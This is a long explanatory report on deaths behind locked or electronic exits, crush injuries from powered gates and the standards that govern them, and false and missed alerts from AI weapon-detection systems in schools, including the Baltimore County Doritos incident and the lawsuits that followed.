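Chicago changed its rules much faster than the lawsuits progressed. National codes already required stairwell doors either to stay unlocked from the stair side or to unlock when the fire alarm sounded, but towers built before 1975 were exempt. The city council removed the exemption three weeks after the fire, according to Security Magazine's *Lessons from a High Rise Fire* (2004). High-rise owners had until 1 January 2005 to leave the stairwell doors unlocked or to fit fail-safe locks that smoke detectors would release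 automatically and staff could release with a single switch. In the meantime, signs on the stair side of each locked door had to show the nearest way back in.

The magazine put the cost at thousands of dollars for each owner. It also noted that the ordinance banned electromagnetic locks, even though these too release when the power is cut and are easy to install in old buildings.

According to ENR, the Illinois fire code required sprinklers or an engineered equivalent in all high-rises, but Chicago exempted old towers and required sprinklers only in new office towers. ENR also reports that state officials underestimated their power to enforce the stricter rule in the city. Firehouse's *Chicago Officials Say City Complying With Recommendations After Deadly Blaze* (2004) reports that by the end of 2004 Chicago's fire commissioner said the city was complying with most of the inquiry's recommendations.

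### Electronic doors in Delhi and Lucknow

Two fires in northern India in June 2026 renewed the argument about locked doors, this time over electronic ones. The evidence that an electronic door trapped people is much stronger for the Delhi fire than for the Lucknow fire.

The Delhi fire, on 3 June, killed 21 people at Flourish Stay, a guesthouse near the hospitals in the Malviya Nagar area. Early reports counted 18 foreigners among the dead, while NDTV's *Rooms In Basement, No Exit* (2026) gives 12 foreigners and nine Indians. According to Hindustan Times' *Malviya Nagar fire news LIVE*, officials said the building had only one way in and out, permanently sealed windows and a sensor-operated main door, and they believed all of these had hampered escape. In The Tribune's *Malviya Nagar blaze among Delhi's deadliest fire tragedies in four years*, residents say the entrance stopped working once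 the fire broke out, so neighbours and firefighters had to smash it with stones and hammers. Singh (2026), in *Malviya Nagar B&B had no fire NOC, one exit, unauthorised cylinders*, also reports that the sensor-operated door failed.

None of these accounts explains the mechanism. A sensor-operated door can trap people even without a lock if its motor stops while the door is closed and they can't push it open by hand. Local people also alleged that guests struggled with digital locks on their bedroom doors. This is harder to assess because hotel card locks normally open from inside with a turn of the handle, even without power. The guests may have had a different kind of lock or been unable to find the handle in the smoke.

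Ordinary locks played a part too. The Indian Express' *South Delhi blaze* reports that police and residents broke the locks on the basement and roof entrances. The guesthouse had permission for six rooms but was running about 25, without the required fire clearance. Police arrested the owner, Lavkesh Bajaj, and invoked the offence of culpable homicide not amounting to murder. Bajaj reportedly told them he owned the business but had no time to manage it. Delhi's government ordered a magistrate's inquiry.

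Nineteen days later, on 22 June, a fire in a commercial building in the Aliganj area of Lucknow killed 15 people, many of them students. NDTV's *Papa, There's Fire, Save Me* reports that 24 people, including the 15 who died, were taken to hospital. Yash, a friend of one of the victims, who worked at an animation company in the building, said the office gate had a thumbprint scanner, locked automatically after the fire spread, and took time to open. Ghosh's *No way out* quotes this account and adds that the authorities had not confirmed that the lock malfunctioned or delayed anyone. The Free Press Journal's *Blueprint Of A Tragedy*, however, states as fact that the fire cut the power and jammed the gate shut.

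That may be what happened, and it is how a fail-secure lock with no release on the inside would behave. But the gate may equally have been working as usual, locked until someone placed a thumb on the scanner, which nobody could do in the dark. The lock may also have made little difference to the number of deaths. Lucknow's chief fire officer told reporters that the smoke in the only staircase was so thick that his crews could not get in that way and had to break through the wall of the house next door. People who got through the gate would have come out into the same smoke. A push button that cut the power to the lock would have been a cheap precaution, but the building would still have needed a second staircase.

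The criminal case has so far centred on the building. Police filed a charge sheet of more than 500 pages after 87 days, according to ETV Bharat's *अलीगंज अग्निकांड* (2026). It covers why people could not get out and names the owner, Virendra Shukla, and three other men. Shukla's brother remained at large. Pardaphash's *अलीगंज अग्निकांड* (2026) reports that a lift stood where the fire exit should have been, and that the building was approved for 20 kilowatts of electricity but drew more than 35.

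Officials had earlier chances to intervene. Amar Ujala's *अलीगंज अग्निकांड* (2026) reports that the city's development authority ordered the unfinished building demolished in 2016, then withdrew the order after the owner swore that it would be a home. Hindustan Times' *Lucknow fire tragedy* adds that the municipal corporation collected commercial taxes on the property for years while the development authority's records still listed the plot as residential. Investigators were considering whether to lower the height above which buildings need fire clearance from 15 metres to 12, because many busy commercial buildings are just under 15 metres tall.

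### An exit that some workers could not use

In June 2024, a fire at the Aricell lithium battery plant in Hwaseong, South Korea, killed 23 workers, most of them Chinese nationals, and injured nine. The emergency exit route ran through an area normally closed to agency workers. The Sun (2025), carrying an AFP report, describes this as a main reason they died. Prosecutors also blamed a locked door for adding to the casualties.

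A restriction like this can be deadly even if every lock releases. An approach sensor unlocks a door only when someone walks up to it, and workers barred from part of a building have little chance to learn that the way out runs through that area. The remedy is to route the exit through areas open to everyone, or at least to walk every worker along the route before there is a fire.

In September 2025 the Suwon District Court sentenced Aricell's chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, to 15 years in prison for breaking South Korea's industrial safety law and its Serious Accidents Punishment Act, which makes owners and chief executives criminally liable for fatal workplace accidents. Park's son, the general manager, also received 15 years. The court found that Park had given almost no instructions on safety and had concerned himself only with his son's reports on business performance. It described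 the fire as a disaster that could have happened at any time.

On 22 April 2026 the Suwon High Court cut the father's sentence to four years and the son's to seven. The Korea Times' *Appeals court cuts battery maker CEO's prison term* (2026) gives two parts of the court's reasoning. The judges found too little evidence that Park had meant to evade liability under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act. They also rejected the prosecution's argument that the company had unlawfully failed to install an emergency exit on the second floor, because the safety regulations do not specify whether each floor must have one.

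The second point is defensible as criminal law, since a court should be slow to imprison someone for not doing something that no rule required. It also shows how much criminal liability can depend on the wording of safety rules. NFPA 101 specifies the height of a release button to within eight inches, but the judges read the Korean regulations as leaving open whether a floor of a battery plant needed its own emergency exit. The bereaved families protested in court, and their lawyer said the ruling had caused them great pain.

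### The side door at Al Noor

A door that unlocks when a fire alarm sounds may stay locked during a shooting. In March 2019 a man attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and murdered 51 people. At the Al Noor mosque, some people trying to escape could not open a side door of the main prayer room, which had an electronic lock. iDigHardware, drawing on an Associated Press report, noted that the door would normally have been open during prayers and that a push button beside it seemed to unlock it.

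American model codes would not have accepted the button as the only release. They would also have required an approach sensor, along with the usual releases triggered by a fire alarm or power cut. Those last two would have helped during the shooting only if someone had set off the alarm or cut the power. The sensor could have helped, as could a push bar, which the International Building Code would require on a door serving a room for more than 50 people. No one knows how many lives a working exit would have saved.

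iDigHardware was also critical of the common practice of locking an exit while a building is empty and trusting someone to unlock it before people arrive. Sooner or later someone forgets, or decides that security matters more that day. Push bars are not proof against this either. On the morning the article appeared, a fire marshal had written to the site about a church where somebody had removed the rods that worked the push-bar latches and fitted bolts at the top and bottom of the doors instead.

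## Powered gates that crush people

A powered gate can injure people when it moves. Its motor, which the trade calls the operator, slides or swings a leaf across a driveway when somebody presses a key fob, enters a code or drives over a sensor in the road. Many gates then close automatically once a car has gone through, so residents of a shared car park don't have to get out to shut them. A leaf can weigh several hundred kilograms, and unless a working sensor stops it, the motor will drive it into a child who is in the way.

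### Where a gate traps people

The most obvious danger is at the closing edge, where the leaf meets the gatepost or a second leaf. The British trade body for gates, the Door & Hardware Federation (DHF), considers a moving leaf a crush hazard wherever it comes within 500 mm of a fixed object, because a person's body needs about that much room. DHF's *Technical Specification TS 011:2019* (2019) also warns that feet can be caught under a swinging leaf.

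A sliding gate is also dangerous where its bars pass the post or fence beside it, because an arm or a small body between the bars can be dragged into the gap. SHP's *Powered gate safety focus of video* describes a young child who was riding on a sliding gate in late 2012 when it carried them into the gap beside the pillar, causing serious internal injuries.

The most dangerous place on a swinging gate is often the hinge. *Risks to pedestrians from crushing zones on electrically powered gates* (2010), a notice from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the death of a nine-year-old outside a block of flats. The child reached through a 160 mm gap between the gate and its brick pillar to press an exit button meant for people inside. The opening gate narrowed the gap to 110 mm and crushed the child.

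That gate had two kinds of sensor. One measured the motor's current and was supposed to stop the gate when it met resistance, but leverage made it ineffective against the forces at the hinge. If a motor cuts out when the far edge of a 3-metre leaf pushes with 400 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a 40 kg load, the same turning effort produces 400 × 3 ÷ 0.1 = 12,000 N ten centimetres from the hinge. The other sensor was a light beam between the pillars, placed to stop the gate from closing on a car, and the child was never in its path.

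### What each safety device misses

A light beam detects only what crosses its line. According to HSE's *Ensuring powered doors and gates are safe*, many beams are there only to protect vehicles, and a pedestrian can easily step over them. Installers also have a reason to limit the beams' sensitivity, since rain, snow and leaves can trip them. A false detection leaves the gate open, which annoys residents and weakens security, but if the beam misses a person, the gate can kill them. A second beam at another height helps, but both may miss someone pressed against the post.

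A pressure edge is a rubber strip that signals the motor when something squashes it. It works only once it touches a person, and it protects only the edge it is fitted to. Even so, HSE considers pressure edges more effective than beams when the gate also has force limiting, which makes the motor stop or reverse when it meets too much resistance.

Force limiting covers the whole leaf in principle, but it is unreliable near the hinge and, DHF warns, in high winds. DHF rules it out altogether as protection against the dragging hazard on sliding gates. HSE considers force limiting alone unlikely to be reliable enough to stop a gate from trapping or crushing someone. The gate must also back off after it stops, because a person it holds without crushing may still be in danger if nobody comes.

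### Manchester and Bridgend, 2010

Two girls died within a week of each other in the summer of 2010, both at the closing edge of a sliding gate.

Semelia Campbell, aged six, was playing with a friend at a housing development in Manchester on 28 June when the gate opened to let a car in. She ran back and forth through the narrowing gap until the gate pinned her against the post. The Independent's *Semelia Campbell* reports that the gate had neither force limitation nor obstacle detection. Her mother pressed the button to open the gate and then tried a remote control, but neither worked, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Girl Died After Being Trapped By Automatic Gate* (2010). A police officer eventually freed her by smashing the control mechanism.

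Police and HSE investigators found that the installer's programming had overridden the motor's safety features, so the gate kept closing with a force of more than a quarter of a ton (Hello Rayo's *Company fined after 6 year-old's death* (2015)). The Journal's *Company fined £50,000 over death of girl trapped in electronic gates* (2015) puts the force at half a tonne. Even the lower figure, about 2,500 N, is six times the European limit for a crushing point.

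Karolina Golabek, aged five, was playing near a gate outside flats in Bridgend, south Wales, on 3 July when it closed automatically after a car had passed and trapped her against the post. A resident found her a short time later. SHP's *£190,000 in fines and costs for firms after child's crushed to death* (2014) reports that the gate closed with a force above 2,000 N, five times the limit. It had too few devices for detecting a person, and these were set incorrectly.

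In a second notice with the same title, issued that September, HSE concluded that in both deaths the gate had not detected the child and nothing had limited its force once it touched her. Working detection or a working force limit might have saved each girl.

### The limits in figures

The European standard for these gates is EN 12453, and the standard for the United States and Canada is UL 325. The European figures in the table come from DHF and HSE. Most of the American figures come from *Vehicular Gate Operators and the ANSI/CAN/UL 325 Standard* (2025) by DASMA, the US door and gate trade association, but the size of the danger zone comes from ManualsLib's *Entrapment Protection*.

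| | EN 12453 | UL 325 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger zone | Gap of 500 mm or less, up to 2.5 m high | Sliding gates: gap under 406 mm (16 inches), up to 1.83 m (6 feet) high |
| Force | 400 N at a crushing point; 1,400 N for an impact in open space | 178 N (40 pounds) for swing gates that rely on a built-in force limiter |
| Time | No more than 0.75 seconds above 150 N, or 5 seconds above 25 N | Reversal must begin within 2 seconds of sensing an obstruction |
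| Devices for automatic gates | In public places, force limits plus presence detection, or detection that prevents any contact | Usually two independent devices in each direction of travel |

The European limits cover how hard and how long a gate may press, while the American rules put more weight on making it release whatever it hits. After its first contact, the gate must reverse at least 2 inches (5 cm). If the motor's built-in sensor then detects a second obstruction, the gate must stop, sound an alarm and stay still until someone within sight of it clears the problem.

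Other parts of UL 325 would have prevented the hinge death that HSE described. DASMA's *ANSI/CAN/UL 325 and Gate Installations* (2025) explains that controls must be at least six feet from any moving part, where nobody can reach them through the gate. Any pedestrians must also have a separate entrance.

Meeting the European force limits does not make a gate safe for every child. HSE cites research from 2003 suggesting that the permitted impact forces may be too high for the most vulnerable people. After the 2010 deaths, HSE found the European standards inadequate in several respects, and the UK formally objected to them in December 2010. The European Commission agreed in decisions published in 2015. HSE's *Revision of Standards for Powered Doors, Gates and Barriers* (2018) calls the 2017 edition of the standard a major step forward but says that complying with it still does not satisfy machinery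 safety law. BSI (2017), the British standards body, warned in a foreword to that edition that the force tests could not be used to judge points such as the hinge area. These gaps don't explain the deaths in Manchester and Bridgend, however, because neither gate met the standard that existed at the time.

### Why the devices must be independent and monitored

As with the releases on a locked exit, a second safety device adds little if both can fail for the same reason. Two beams at the same height will both miss a child crouching below them. A beam and a pressure edge have different blind spots, so UL 325 does not allow the same type of device to count twice.

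Monitoring detects sensors that have stopped working. Some pressure edges signal by closing an electrical circuit. If the wire breaks, the circuit stays open, just as it does when nobody is touching the edge, so without monitoring the motor would run as if the path were clear. DASMA (2015) described changes that took effect in 2016 and require the motor to check each external sensor at least once in every cycle of opening and closing. If a sensor is missing or faulty, the gate will move in the direction that sensor protects only while someone holds down a button or moves the gate by hand.

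The check also makes it harder for a careless installer to leave out the sensors, because the motor must not run until the minimum number of devices is connected and enabled. That might have prevented the Manchester death, where the gate had safeguards but its settings made them ineffective. But monitoring can't detect whether a working beam is pointed at the right place. DASMA says the standard cannot specify sensor positions because every site is different, and leaves that judgement partly to the installer.

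A fault can also develop between checks. Because a single failure can kill, HSE wants the test to run before each movement where the technology allows.

### Two and a half seconds

A powered gate can close too quickly for someone watching on camera to stop it in time. An edge moving at 0.2 metres a second crosses the last half metre in 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 seconds, but it pins a child whose body is 15 cm deep after only 0.35 ÷ 0.2 = 1.75 seconds. Assume, for illustration, that an operator already watching the right screen needs one second to notice the child and one to press the button, and that the video and the command together take another half second. The gate stops after 2.5 seconds, when it has been pressing on the child for three-quarters of a second. At UL 325's speed limit for sliding gates at homes and public buildings, about 0.3 metres a second, the gap closes in 1.6 seconds.

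DHF accepts a person as the safeguard under hold-to-run control, where the gate moves only while a trained person presses the control. In the last half metre, a sliding gate may travel no more than 50 mm after release. DHF requires the operator to see the leaf directly, not by video. Hold-to-run is safer than a stop button because the gate stops if a distracted operator lets go. But it is too slow for a busy car park, so most gates there run automatically.

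### Who answered for the deaths

British law puts the heaviest duties on whoever assembles the working gate. A motor maker usually supplies what the law calls "partly completed machinery". A contractor who combines it with a gate, even an old manual one, normally becomes the legal manufacturer and must show that the result is safe, according to HSE's *Legal responsibilities*. Maintenance firms must leave a gate safe after working on it, and landlords and managing agents have a continuing duty to the public. Health and safety law does not apply to owners of gates at private homes.

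These duties overlapped in the Bridgend case. John Glen (Installation Services) replaced a broken motor and put the gate back into use without properly testing its force or whether it stopped at an obstruction. Tremorfa, the maintenance contractor, visited twice, the second time six weeks before Karolina died, and never measured the closing force. Both companies pleaded guilty to health and safety offences. In June 2014 the court fined John Glen £60,000 and Tremorfa £50,000, and ordered each to pay £40,000 in costs. An HSE inspector said that either company could have prevented the death.

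In Manchester, Cheshire Gates and Automation, which had installed the gate two months before Semelia died, pleaded guilty to corporate manslaughter. Prosecutors said that the director had received an HSE bulletin about the danger to children and that he and a co-worker had not read the installation manuals. The company's barrister replied that it had not helped design the gates and had been told there would be no pedestrian access. Whoever specified the gate may therefore share the blame, but this did not excuse a motor that kept pushing against an obstruction, because even at a gate meant only for vehicles, a driver can get out of the car.

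The judge fined the company £50,000 in December 2015. Crown Office Chambers' *John Cooper KC & Dominic Kay appear in electric gate manslaughter cases* (2015) records that the company had seven years to pay and that there was no order for costs. The fine was the same as Tremorfa's and £10,000 less than John Glen's, although corporate manslaughter is the more serious offence. The long repayment period suggests that the installer had little money. The prosecution offered no evidence against the director, and he was cleared of manslaughter, according to Vigilance's *Powered gate safety under spotlight following court hearing*.

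Individuals have sometimes faced heavier penalties over gates that fell. A woman near Norwich died in 2013 when a 300 kg gate slid off its track because it had no safety stops. SHP reported that the installer went to prison for three and a half years and his employer was fined £12,000. In Kent, a 400 kg gate fell in 2021, and the contractors replaced the broken parts without fixing the cause. It fell again in 2022 and gave the homeowner life-changing injuries. Kent County Council's *Life-changing injuries caused by an unsafe gate* reports that in April 2025 the supplier was fined £30,000 and its subcontractor was given 200 hours of community service. WorkSafe Victoria's *Company fined $350,000 after fatal gate crush* (2024) describes a similar case in Australia, where a gate fell on a truck driver after a repair company had removed its motor. These gates needed a strong enough stop at the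 end of the track, and a beam or pressure edge would not have helped.

On 22 July 2026 a resident of a building in St Petersburg opened a sliding gate electronically to drive out, and a boy tried to squeeze between the gate and the wall. He later died in hospital. RIA Novosti (2026) reports a criminal case for causing death by negligence, and Life.ru adds that investigators questioned the driver as a suspect. Neither account mentions what sensors the gate had. If it had none on that side, the driver could have looked carefully and still missed a boy who ran up afterwards, and the stronger case would be against whoever installed or maintained the gate. The gate was opening at the time, which shows why UL 325 generally requires protection in both directions.

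### Have the standards reduced deaths?

The best available count for Britain and Ireland is seven deaths and at least nine serious injuries in the ten years to 2015, given by DHF spokesman Neil Sampson in Vigilance's *Sentence follows death of child crushed by unsafe gate*. He also cited an estimate that 70% of the UK's 500,000 automated gates were unsafe. The article does not explain how that estimate was made, and DHF has an interest in a high figure because it sells training in gate safety.

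These figures work out to about one death a year for every 700,000 gates. The risk from a typical gate is very small, though it must be much higher where children play beside one that nobody has tested. With so few deaths, progress is also hard to measure. If the underlying rate stayed at seven deaths a decade, chance alone would produce three or fewer in about one decade out of twelve, so even a fall by more than half would be weak evidence that the standards had worked.

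The safeguards appear to work where installers fit them. HSE reports that well-chosen pressure edges can keep impact forces far below the European maximum, whereas the Bridgend gate closed with five times the permitted force. Gates already in use are a harder problem, because UL 325 does not require owners to upgrade them. Several model building codes refer to UL 325, but DASMA lists only Nevada as having made compliance a state law. The standard's next revision, which takes effect in September 2027, will require most vehicle gate motors to have a built-in manual release with instructions marked on the motor, according to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2026). DASMA advises owners to replace any motor made before 2000, because it may have nowhere to connect a safety sensor.

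## AI gun detection in schools

AI gun detection systems send images to people who decide whether to call armed police, so several people normally have to miss a mistake before it can hurt anyone. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewers caught a false alert within two minutes, but police still handcuffed students at gunpoint.

### From camera frame to police call

The detectors use cameras that a school already owns. Software takes frames from the video, picks out people and the objects near them, and labels each object, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). The software also estimates how likely an object is to be a gun. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the image goes to a reviewer who works for the vendor.

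Omnilert and ZeroEyes are two of the main American suppliers of AI gun detection. Jacobs's *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* reports that ZeroEyes trained its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm. Its human reviewers, whom ZeroEyes (2026) describes as military and police veterans, see a blank screen until the software flags something. The company advertises alerts to the police and the school in as little as three to five seconds after detection. At that speed, a reviewer has at most a few seconds to tell a rifle from something that resembles one.

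Baltimore County's schools, which use Omnilert, have a second human check. Omnilert's staff pass plausible images to the district's safety office, which either cancels the alert or validates it and notifies the police.

The method works only if a camera can see the gun. A ZeroEyes executive, Christopher Heilig, acknowledged this in FOX 2 Detroit's *Metro Detroit schools implement AI gun detection system to better protect students*, but argued that past attackers usually had their guns out as they entered the building.

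### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*. The first entry and the dispatch time come from the students' later lawsuit, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| 20 October 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6:30 p.m. | Taki Allen, aged 16, and three friends wait outside the school for a ride home from football practice. Allen has a bag of Doritos from his coach. |
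| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert after its software flags an object in Allen's hand and its reviewer approves the image. |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police officer who works with schools review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal, Kate Smith, reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. He calls the local precinct. |
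| 7:21 p.m. | Police send officers to the school. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

Allen said several officers pointed their guns at him and yelled at him to get on the ground. They handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a police car and searched him, but found only the Doritos bag, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*.

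Accounts differ on what happened to his friends. The students allege that officers ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that police detained all four but searched only one.

### Why the cancellation did not reach the officers

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported the following month. According to the Baltimore Banner's account of the findings, the alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. Smith opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. Smith told them she noticed that message only after police said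 they had cleared the school grounds.

The district had sent Smith the alert only to keep her informed, and the decision belonged to the safety office. But the picture showed what might be an armed student at her school, so it isn't surprising that she acted on it. The district's spokeswoman first said that Smith had followed protocol by contacting the school officer, then clarified that administrators should work directly with the central office. If the spokeswoman was unsure of the procedure, a principal could be too.

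The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it produced no attendance logs, so the investigators could not verify this. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, the inspector general found that Smith had received no Omnilert training. According to the same article, Smith told the school officer that the object "might not" be a weapon. By the time officers arrived, the report they were responding to was of a person with a weapon and no longer included her doubt.

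The police could also have stopped the response. A police sergeant had helped cancel the alert, and the cancellation went to everyone who had received the alert. But Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, reports that the officers who went to the school had not seen the cancellation. Nobody who handled the call after 7:17 seems to have checked whether the alert was still active, though a call to the safety office would have told them. The inspector general warned that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

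The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train school executives and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all its administrators in November.

Changing the alerts is probably more reliable than training, because people forget procedures they rarely use. If the link had opened on a page marked "cancelled", Smith would almost certainly have noticed. A screenshot would still show the suspected gun after the alert was cancelled, so police dispatchers also need to be able to look up an alert's current status.

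### Was the system biased?

Allen and his three friends are Black, and the inspector general examined complaints that the software targeted students of colour but found no bias. The office attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers at hip or pocket level. Omnilert also blamed the lighting and the colour of the bag, and said the image still looked like a gun to most people. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it "looked like a bag of chips."

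The Baltimore Banner reports that the finding was based partly on the argument that the software does not use race or gender and analyzes only a moving object. That rules out deliberate targeting, but it doesn't show that the software makes mistakes equally often for everyone. A classifier could, for example, have more trouble separating a dark object from a dark hand in poor light. Comparing false alerts for students with different skin tones on the same cameras would show whether error rates differ.

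Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes race played a part. He questions how the technology treats dark-skinned people. He also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white, which testing the software cannot determine.

### The students' lawsuit

Allen, Yui-Osa Ogbeide, Devon Thompson Jr. and Keith Winfield III sued in Baltimore County Circuit Court on 17 November 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, Baltimore County, its Board of Education, Smith, police officers and the district's head of school safety. The students claim unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment, negligence and gross negligence. They want damages and an order barring the schools from using Omnilert until training and procedures improve. No court has ruled on their allegations.

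They allege that the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun, and that Smith sent the school officer a screenshot without acknowledging the cancellation. They also quote text messages in which Smith and the officer joked about the mistake afterwards. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the lawsuit also alleges that the police officers had the picture of Allen with the bag but did not review it before drawing their guns.

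Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, says Smith overrode the cancellation, while the inspector general says she missed it. The difference could matter a great deal to the claim of gross negligence, because knowingly reviving a cancelled alert would be much worse than failing to read a text message.

Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it was sorry for the students' fear and would respond in court. It said it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". It also said that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. In 2025 the company had said its system "operated as designed".

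On the established facts, most of the blame for the armed response lies with people and procedures outside Omnilert. The district chose who received alerts and was responsible for training them, and the police sent officers without checking. But Omnilert's own reviewer had approved the image. The inspector general also found that the design of the alerts could contribute to such mistakes (Matthews, *What is Omnilalert?*, 2026). The week the students sued, the district confirmed that it still used Omnilert in all its schools (TMZ, *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

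### Were 99% of the alerts false?

Matthews explains that the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the Omnilert alerts forwarded to the Baltimore County school district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. The students allege that more than 99% of Omnilert's alerts in the county were false positives, and several news outlets have wrongly attributed that figure to the inspector general.

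An alert can be correct, or at least reasonable, without needing a police response, and some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. But a call to the police does not prove that anyone had a gun. In November 2025, officers searched Parkville High, another school in the district, after an Omnilert warning and found no threat, according to CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. The system's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is therefore unknown, though it may well be below 1% if only real guns count.

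The inspector general also found that Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of what the software flagged. At that rate, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the district, and fewer than four would justify a call to the police. The alleged 90% score for Allen's bag deserves little trust if it was meant as a probability, because nine in ten alerts that scored as high as his would then have to involve a real gun.

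Low precision at this stage is tolerable because a trained person can dismiss a false alert in about a minute. Engel puts the county's false positives at 12 a day across 165 schools, or about one per school every two weeks, which a central office can easily review. The consequences are much worse if even one of those alerts reaches armed officers as a report of a person with a weapon.

### The gun that Omnilert missed

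Nine months before the Kenwood alert, the same company's system, Omnilert, failed to detect a real gun before a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. On 22 January 2025 Solomon Henderson, a 17-year-old student there, walked from a restroom to the cafeteria and fired ten shots within 17 seconds. He killed Josselin Corea Escalante, who was 16, and then himself.

Omnilert told Undark that the location had cameras, but that Henderson had not brandished the gun in view of any running its software. The company now recommends enabling detection on every eligible camera, which suggests that some of Antioch's cameras were not using it. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) gives a slightly different explanation from Omnilert, that the gunman was too far from the cameras for an accurate reading.

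On either account, a lower alarm threshold might not have helped. If the gun was not visible to any active camera, lowering the threshold could have caused many more false alerts without detecting it. The school did not have metal detectors, which can find a gun under clothing. Critics of the district told Undark that metal detectors would probably have found Henderson's gun.

Even perfect detection in the cafeteria would have given people little time. If Henderson drew the gun just before firing and an alert went out five seconds after his first shot, he would have finished shooting about 12 seconds after the alert. Police could not have arrived by then, though an automatic announcement might have got some students moving. The technology is more useful when an attacker crosses a car park with a rifle in hand, because staff then have time to lock the doors.

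Antonyous Henin sued Omnilert and its installer, System Integrations, on 1 May 2026. A bullet had grazed him, according to Landymore in *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. He claims that Omnilert's product was defective and that the company failed to warn of its limits. He also alleges misrepresentation and a breach of Tennessee's consumer protection law, under which he seeks triple damages. He claims that the installer negligently set up or positioned the cameras. No court has decided these claims.

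The claim about warnings could succeed even if the software worked as intended. Omnilert had advertised "unparalleled reliability" and detection before a shot is fired, and Henin alleges that it did not adequately disclose how much detection depended on lighting, distance and camera placement. A school that knew those limits might have bought metal detectors as well. After the shooting, Omnilert reportedly removed its references to reliability and added a disclosure about false alerts. Security Business notes that courts generally do not admit later improvements as proof of liability, because companies might otherwise avoid making them.

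### A clarinet carried like a rifle

On 9 December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after ZeroEyes flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. Reason's *Brickbat* (2025) reports that human reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police, which fits the company's own description of its process. OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, leaves out the reviewers and attributes the lockdown to the software acting automatically.

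According to the AI Incident Database, ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo defended the decision, telling The Washington Post, "We don't think we made an error." He said that the student had held the clarinet like a rifle and that it was "better to dispatch than not dispatch".

Alaimo has a point about the decision, since a reviewer who has only seconds to decide and sees what looks like a rifle in a school should probably send help. But the alert was still a false positive, and parents and police need to know how often such alerts happen. Alaimo's position is also hard to reconcile with a brochure in which ZeroEyes claims that human verification ensures "no false alerts".

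The school's principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. That advice is sensible for replica guns, but a band student can't be expected to consider how a clarinet looks on camera. The district pays $250,000 for the service and, Jacobs reports, declined to say whether the system had ever stopped a real threat. In WKMG's *Why AI and a student with a clarinet* (2025), a supporter of the technology called on the district to be more open about what had happened and why.

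### Scanners at the school door

Other systems screen students for hidden weapons as they come in. These systems cover the gap that mattered at Antioch but have trouble with the metal and electronics students carry.

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania disabled an AI weapons detector in 2026. It used Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras, and its software looked for changes in the radio waves that might indicate a weapon. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that it kept confusing weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, and its superintendent said the system was nowhere near that. The manufacturer, CurvePoint, replied that Hempfield was a test site and not an operational deployment. The district will get its money back and has kept its older walk-through detector.

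Meeting the target would not have solved the problem. If a school has 1,500 students and the scanner wrongly flags 5% of them, staff must search 75 innocent students every morning. A school can manage that if each search takes a few seconds at a table, but it cannot call the police each time.

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners that use AI to look for concealed weapons without requiring students to empty their pockets. In 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in a backpack through its scanners and later stabbed a classmate, according to police. The victim sued the company, the city and the school district. His lawyers pointed to a test report that gave Evolv high marks for detecting knives. Evolv had paid for the report but presented it as fully independent, according to Louisville Public Media (2023).

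The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cited the Utica stabbing in November 2024 when it accused Evolv of deceptively advertising its scanners' ability to detect weapons. A settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products and required it to let schools cancel their contracts, though schools could choose to keep the scanners.

Baltimore City, a separate school system from Baltimore County, kept using Evolv. Its scanners process about 14,000 students each morning in 27 high schools, and about 30% of entries trigger an alert, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or 750,000 over a 180-day school year, nearly all for things like laptops and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one full school year and one BB gun during part of the next.

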